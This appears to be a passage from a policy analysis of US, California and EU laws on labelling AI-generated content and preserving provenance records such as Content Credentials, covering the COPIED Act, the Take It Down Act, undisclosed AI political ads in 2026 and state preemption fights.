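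Farid's warning about false security applies to voluntary labels too, but the problem could be more serious under a mandate. Suppose a feed has 1,000 posts, AI made 200 of them, and 10 of those are scams. If companies voluntarily label 70 of the 200, 130 of the 930 unlabelled posts are AI-generated, or 14 percent. If a law gets everyone except the scammers to comply, that falls to 10 of 810, or about 1 percent. Viewers then have good reason to trust unlabelled posts more, which makes the 10 unlabelled scams more believable. Brookman's answer was to be open about the limits of labels and to make platforms responsible for finding fraud as well.

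How much a mandate threatens privacy depends on what it requires. Compulsory credentials for photos could expose people like the documentary filmmaker in WITNESS's scenario, but nobody who testified asked for that requirement. A label on AI output only needs to identify the software. Farid also wanted AI services to check their customers' identities as banks do, so that creators would know they were not anonymous. That is more intrusive, and Congress could require labels without it. If platforms had to display credentials, they might publish a name or location that somebody forgot was in the file, which is a good reason to adopt Ibrahim's suggestion that platforms be free to leave such details out.

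Mandatory disclosure also faces a constitutional objection, because the First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. No witness discussed compelled speech in any depth. Farid came closest when he predicted First Amendment challenges to Minnesota and California laws on election deepfakes.

The usual starting point for required commercial disclosures is *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), in which the Supreme Court allowed a state to require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information in advertising. Under that standard, an AI company would probably have a weak case against a rule requiring it to state that its software made an image. A satirist or a political campaign would have a stronger case, because the government would be adding words to political expression. A label with no judgement about the content,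 as Farid suggested, is the easiest kind to defend.

### Undisclosed AI in the 2026 campaign

The November 2026 midterm elections were a rough test of how often people disclose AI when they might prefer not to. By early September, the Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks political advertising, had identified at least 164 ads made or enhanced with AI (*At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle*, 2026). By mid-October it had found 220, with at least $137 million behind them (Greenwood, *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*, 2026). Fortune's Rogelberg (2026) reported in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* that more than 70 percent of the videos had no disclaimer or disclosure, which would be at least 154 of the 220.

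Disclosure was not entirely voluntary in these elections. Dale Leal (2026) noted in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* that no federal rule covered AI in political ads. Some states had their own rules, and Franz and Ridout (2026), in *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, blamed this patchwork for the many ads without a disclosure. Some of the campaigns that did disclose were presumably obeying a state law, so the share that volunteered was probably below 30 percent. The researchers may also have missed AI ads that looked real, especially unlabelled ones. However, the count includes ads that AI only enhanced, and for some of those the lack of disclosure may have mattered little to viewers.

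The figure measures whether advertisers told viewers about AI, so it can't show how many used Content Credentials or how well the standard worked. A campaign could have released a video with a valid credential in the file but no notice on the screen, or the reverse, and television viewers never receive the file.

Ibrahim hoped that honest sources would identify themselves once they had the means. Most of these advertisers already had the means, since a line of text on the screen costs almost nothing, but they left it out. They apparently saw no advantage in telling viewers, which is the same lack of incentive that Ibrahim had described to Hickenlooper.

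Indicator's platform tests are more direct evidence about the display of labels, because the platforms had adopted labelling voluntarily and still failed to label most of the AI posts in the first round. But a law that only required platforms to label AI content would not fix the incompatible metadata behind some of the later failures. The law would also have to specify a common format, or set a success rate and let companies decide how to reach it.

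## The bills before the committee and what became of them

When Ibrahim testified, Congress already had a bill that would have stopped platforms from stripping credentials. It was one of five bipartisan AI bills that Hickenlooper listed in his opening statement, saying he hoped to see them passed into law "in the coming weeks". Only one of the five, the Take It Down Act, has clearly become law. It passed into law six months after the hearing and does not deal with where content comes from.

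### The five bills

Three of the five were broad bills about developing and checking AI. As Hickenlooper described them in the Senate Commerce Committee's record, the Future of AI Innovation Act would have brought government, companies and universities together to promote AI innovation. The Validation and Evaluation for Trustworthy AI (VET AI) Act would have created a voluntary framework for outside audits of AI systems. The AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act, which came closest to Ibrahim's subject, would have increased research into content authenticity and required companies to be open with consumers about AI.

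The committee approved all three bills in July 2024, but they lapsed when that Congress ended on 3 January 2025. A member must reintroduce a lapsed bill to revive it, and the committee's earlier approval no longer counts. It is unclear whether later versions of these three got any further.

The COPIED Act had not had a committee vote by the time of the hearing, and it lapsed too. Cantwell, Blackburn and Martin Heinrich of New Mexico reintroduced it on 9 April 2025. The Intellectual Property Owners Association's *IP Legislation Tracker* (2026) still listed it as in committee in June 2026. It will lapse again on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

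The Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including fakes made with AI. The Senate passed it two weeks after the hearing, but the House did not vote on it in time. Cruz and Klobuchar reintroduced it in January 2025, the House passed it by 409 votes to 2 in April, and President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025. The criminal penalties took effect immediately. Platforms had until 19 May 2026 to set up a way for people to report images, and must now remove an image within 48 hours of a valid report.

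This law was much easier to pass than one on provenance. A platform's duty to remove an image depends on whether the person in it consented, so nobody has to prove that AI made it or agree on a technical standard. Senators had also met people who needed the law, including Mani. Cruz, who had intervened for the Texas family she described, became chairman of the Commerce Committee in January 2025, and Melania Trump campaigned for the bill. Digital rights groups warned that the 48-hour deadline would lead platforms to delete lawful images without checking them, but they persuaded very few members of Congress.

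### What the COPIED Act would require

The U.S. Senate's COPIED Act (2025), short for the *Content Origin Protection and Integrity from Edited and Deepfaked Media Act*, defines content provenance information as "state-of-the-art, machine-readable information" about the origin and history of digital content. A Content Credential would meet that definition, though the bill doesn't mention C2PA. A bare "AI" tag in an older metadata format might not, since it records almost no history and is hardly state of the art.

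The bill would have the head of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set up a partnership with industry to develop voluntary standards for provenance, watermarks and detection. NIST would also run prize competitions with two other federal agencies, research how well the techniques withstand tampering, and start a public education campaign within a year.

Starting two years after enactment, anyone who commercially offers a tool made primarily for creating synthetic content would have to let users attach provenance information indicating that the content is synthetic. If a user chose to attach it, the provider would have to take reasonable steps to make it hard to remove. A similar duty would apply to tools for making or substantially changing creative works, which probably includes cameras and photo editors.

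Users would choose whether to turn the option on, so a scammer could leave it off. OpenAI was already doing more than this voluntarily with ChatGPT's images in 2024.

The limits on AI training are much stricter. Nobody could knowingly use a creative work that has provenance information to train an AI system for a commercial purpose, or to generate synthetic content, without the owner's express consent. The user would also have to meet the owner's terms, including any payment. The same would apply if the user should have known that somebody had illegally removed the information. In effect, an owner who attached a credential to a photograph could decide who trains AI on it, even if the credential didn't mention training.

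### A platform that strips a credential

Suppose a freelance photographer uploads a picture of a flooded street, signed with a credential, to a photo-sharing site. The site has had 30 million monthly users all year but earns only $20 million. Its software shrinks each picture and deletes the credential to save space.

The bill covers websites and apps available in the United States with annual revenue of at least $50 million, or at least 25 million monthly active users in three or more of the preceding 12 months. The site meets the user threshold, so it is covered despite its low revenue. It has removed provenance information, which users can no longer access. The bill would make this removal illegal.

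Nobody would have to show that the site meant to deceive anyone. Everyone else would break the rule only by removing the information knowingly and in furtherance of an unfair or deceptive commercial practice. Existing copyright law also restricts removing information such as a photographer's name, but it requires proof that whoever removed it knew, or had reason to know, that this would help or hide infringement.

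Platforms may remove provenance records only for research to improve their own security, and the removal must be necessary and proportionate to that purpose. Saving space doesn't qualify, nor does protecting a photographer's privacy, even if she asks the site to take her name out of the record. She could remove her name herself before uploading the photo, as long as she wasn't deceiving anyone, but she would have to know it was there.

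Even if the site kept the credential, the shrunken picture would no longer match it unless the site added a new credential. The bill doesn't specify whether a site that leaves the mismatch has "disabled" the record.

The bill also doesn't require the site to display anything to users. The site seems to comply, even without an icon or a label, if the credential stays in the file and users can access it. The bill would have barred the eight platforms from stripping the credential from The Washington Post's Sora video, but it would not have required them to tell viewers that the video was fake.

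The photographer could sue for an injunction, compensation and her legal costs within four years of discovering the removal. She might have difficulty proving how much money she lost because a credential disappeared. The Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general could also bring cases.

Under the Senate bill, there might be no private person able to sue over an AI-generated picture. The bill gives the right to sue to owners of works of authorship, and a federal appeals court ruled in 2025 that copyright requires a human author. People deceived by a fake stripped of its provenance data could not sue under the bill. That is a strange result for a bill that came up at a hearing on fraud, and it suggests that its drafters were thinking mainly of artists.

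### Arguments over the COPIED Act

Artists and the media are the bill's main supporters. At the hearing, Blackburn brought it up while describing songwriters and entertainers who wanted help with AI. SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, and the National Association of Broadcasters endorsed the 2024 version. They argue that AI companies take creative work without permission and use it to make competing products, an argument that also appears in the bill's opening findings.

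Another good argument for the removal ban, unrelated to artists, is that camera makers and AI companies have little reason to invest in credentials if platforms delete them. No single company can fix that.

The training limits are harder to defend as written. In 2025 two federal judges in California ruled for AI companies that had trained on copyrighted books, finding fair use on the facts before them. The COPIED Act would require consent to train on credentialed works even where the training would be fair use. It has a clause protecting copyright owners' existing rights but none protecting fair use.

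The wording is also very broad, since it covers training any system that uses AI "or an algorithm". A company building a commercial deepfake detector needs many genuine photographs to train it, and signed ones would be especially useful because their origin is known. Under the bill, the company would need permission from the owner of each signed photograph. An exception for detection and security research would be easy to write, but the bill's research exception applies only to platforms that remove provenance information.

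The usual objection to labelling laws is that fraudsters won't comply. This objection is weaker against the removal ban than against the rule on AI tools, because the ban regulates large companies that are easy to find. The ban and the training limits don't depend on each other, so Congress could pass the ban and leave the dispute over training for another bill.

### What Truepic asked for

Ibrahim did not endorse any of these bills by name. He asked Congress for education, for support for universities and research institutions studying how provenance could scale, for more hearings like that one, and for attention to NIST's work.

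The AI Public Awareness and Education Campaign Act, introduced by Schatz and Senator Todd Young of Indiana, best matched his first request but was not on Hickenlooper's list. It cleared the Commerce Committee in 2024 but lapsed with the others. The COPIED Act's education campaign would be narrower and closer to Truepic's business, since it would have to cover provenance and watermarks as well as deepfakes.

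The AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act and the COPIED Act would both have increased federal research on authenticity. But the COPIED Act assigns the research to NIST and doesn't authorise any money for it, so universities would benefit mainly by winning prizes or joining the partnership. The act does meet the request about NIST, and its partnership could serve as one of the forums for sharing good practice that Ibrahim suggested in his answer to Cantwell. As Hickenlooper described them, none of the bills included the tax incentives or agency purchases that Ibrahim proposed in the same answer.

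Congress could have met all of these requests without imposing any duty on platforms or AI companies. Ibrahim didn't ask for the removal ban, which would probably do more for Content Credentials than any of his requests.

### California's rules

Hickenlooper showed the subcommittee a map of state deepfake laws and complained about the "patchwork". He wanted a consistent federal approach, but California has gone ahead with its own approach.

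Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California AI Transparency Act, SB 942, in September 2024, two months before the hearing. A 2025 amendment, AB 853, added duties for platforms. It also delayed the act's start from 1 January to 2 August 2026, according to Orrick's *California delays its AI Transparency Act and passes new content laws* (2025). Newsom signed two more amendments on 30 September 2026. One, SB 1000, took effect immediately and rewrote the rules for AI companies.

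Those companies must now put a hidden record in the images, video and audio that their systems create or alter, as far as technically feasible. The text of SB 1000, published by CalMatters (2026), requires the record to include the company's name, the system and version, the date and time, and a unique identifier, and to follow or work with widely recognised industry standards. Companies must also offer a free tool that checks for the record. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) notes two large changes from the original law: the rules no longer apply only to systems with more than a million monthly users, and companies no longer have to offer users a visible label.

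The platform rules begin on 1 January 2027 and apply to social networks, file-sharing services, search engines and mass messaging services with more than two million monthly users. The other September amendment, AB 2713 (final text in GovBuddy's *AB 2713*, 2026), requires these platforms to look for provenance data and tell users clearly whether it identifies the content as AI-made or camera-made. Platforms must let users inspect the data, and must not knowingly strip it where keeping it is technically feasible.

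| | COPIED Act (proposed) | California law, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| AI tools | Must let users attach a record, two years after enactment | Must attach a hidden record; in force since August 2026 |
| AI-generated text | Covered | Not covered |
| Platform removes the record | Illegal, whether or not it did so knowingly | Illegal if done knowingly and avoidable, from January 2027 |
| Platform shows the record | No duty | Required from January 2027 |
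| Who can sue | Federal Trade Commission, state officials, owners of works | State attorney general, city attorneys, county counsel |

California's law protects the photographer's privacy better. Platforms don't have to keep or display personal information, and the ban on stripping covers only signatures and data that can't reasonably be linked to a particular user. The site in the earlier example could remove her name but would have to keep the record that a camera took the picture.

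The law also addresses part of the compatibility problem that Indicator found in its tests. Platforms can ignore formats that don't work with widely adopted specifications from an established standards body, but they can't choose to read only one company's records. LinkedIn would probably have to start reading the older metadata that Meta uses. It is less clear whether the law still applies after someone takes a screenshot. The rules cover records "otherwise associated with" content, which could include a copy on a server that a platform can find only by matching a fingerprint.

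According to Mayer Brown (2025), websites that offer AI models for download must not knowingly host any that fail to add the required disclosures from January 2027. This gives model makers a reason to build the disclosures in, though users could still remove them. Camera makers face duties from January 2028.

The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and TechInformed reports that each day of noncompliance counts as a separate violation. If a court counted only days, a platform that ignored the law for a year would owe about $1.8 million, which a large company could easily afford. The total could be far higher if the court counted every stripped picture.

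### The European Union

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act similarly requires AI companies to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable way, so that software can detect them as AI-made. Anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial, with lighter rules for art and satire and an exception for law enforcement. For most companies, fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

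These duties apply from 2 August 2026, a date deliberately matched to California's. Maxwell (2026) reported in *California, European Union Enact Laws Requiring Embedded Data on AI-Generated Images* that State Senator Josh Becker, who wrote the California law, worked with European lawmakers. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving AI systems already on the market until February 2027 to add the marks.

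Article 50 does not require platforms to preserve or display the marks. California has gone further in this respect than the EU law, which Ibrahim had thought might be too strict for Americans.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 that told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", and in July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement arguing that some state laws conflict with federal rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) noted on 29 November that none of these is a statute. An executive order cannot cancel a state law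 by itself, so California's rules stand unless a court blocks or Congress overrides them.

The main House bill now poses less of a threat to state laws on labelling AI images. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a draft published in June 2026 by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would have overridden state AI laws for three years. The version they introduced, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from adding duties for AI developers on openness about risks, outside audits and incident reporting. Labelling AI images doesn't obviously fall under any of these, and a social network displaying somebody else's provenance record isn't acting as a developer. In November Trahan proposed letting states keep any law more protective than the federal one.

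Blackburn has supported federal action on both sides of this question. She co-sponsors the COPIED Act, which would add to California's rules because it has no clause overriding state laws. In December 2025, she also announced plans for a bill to write Trump's executive order into law, according to the Copyright Alliance's *Copyright in Congress*. A broad federal override is less likely in the near term because Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, the same month California's platform rules begin.
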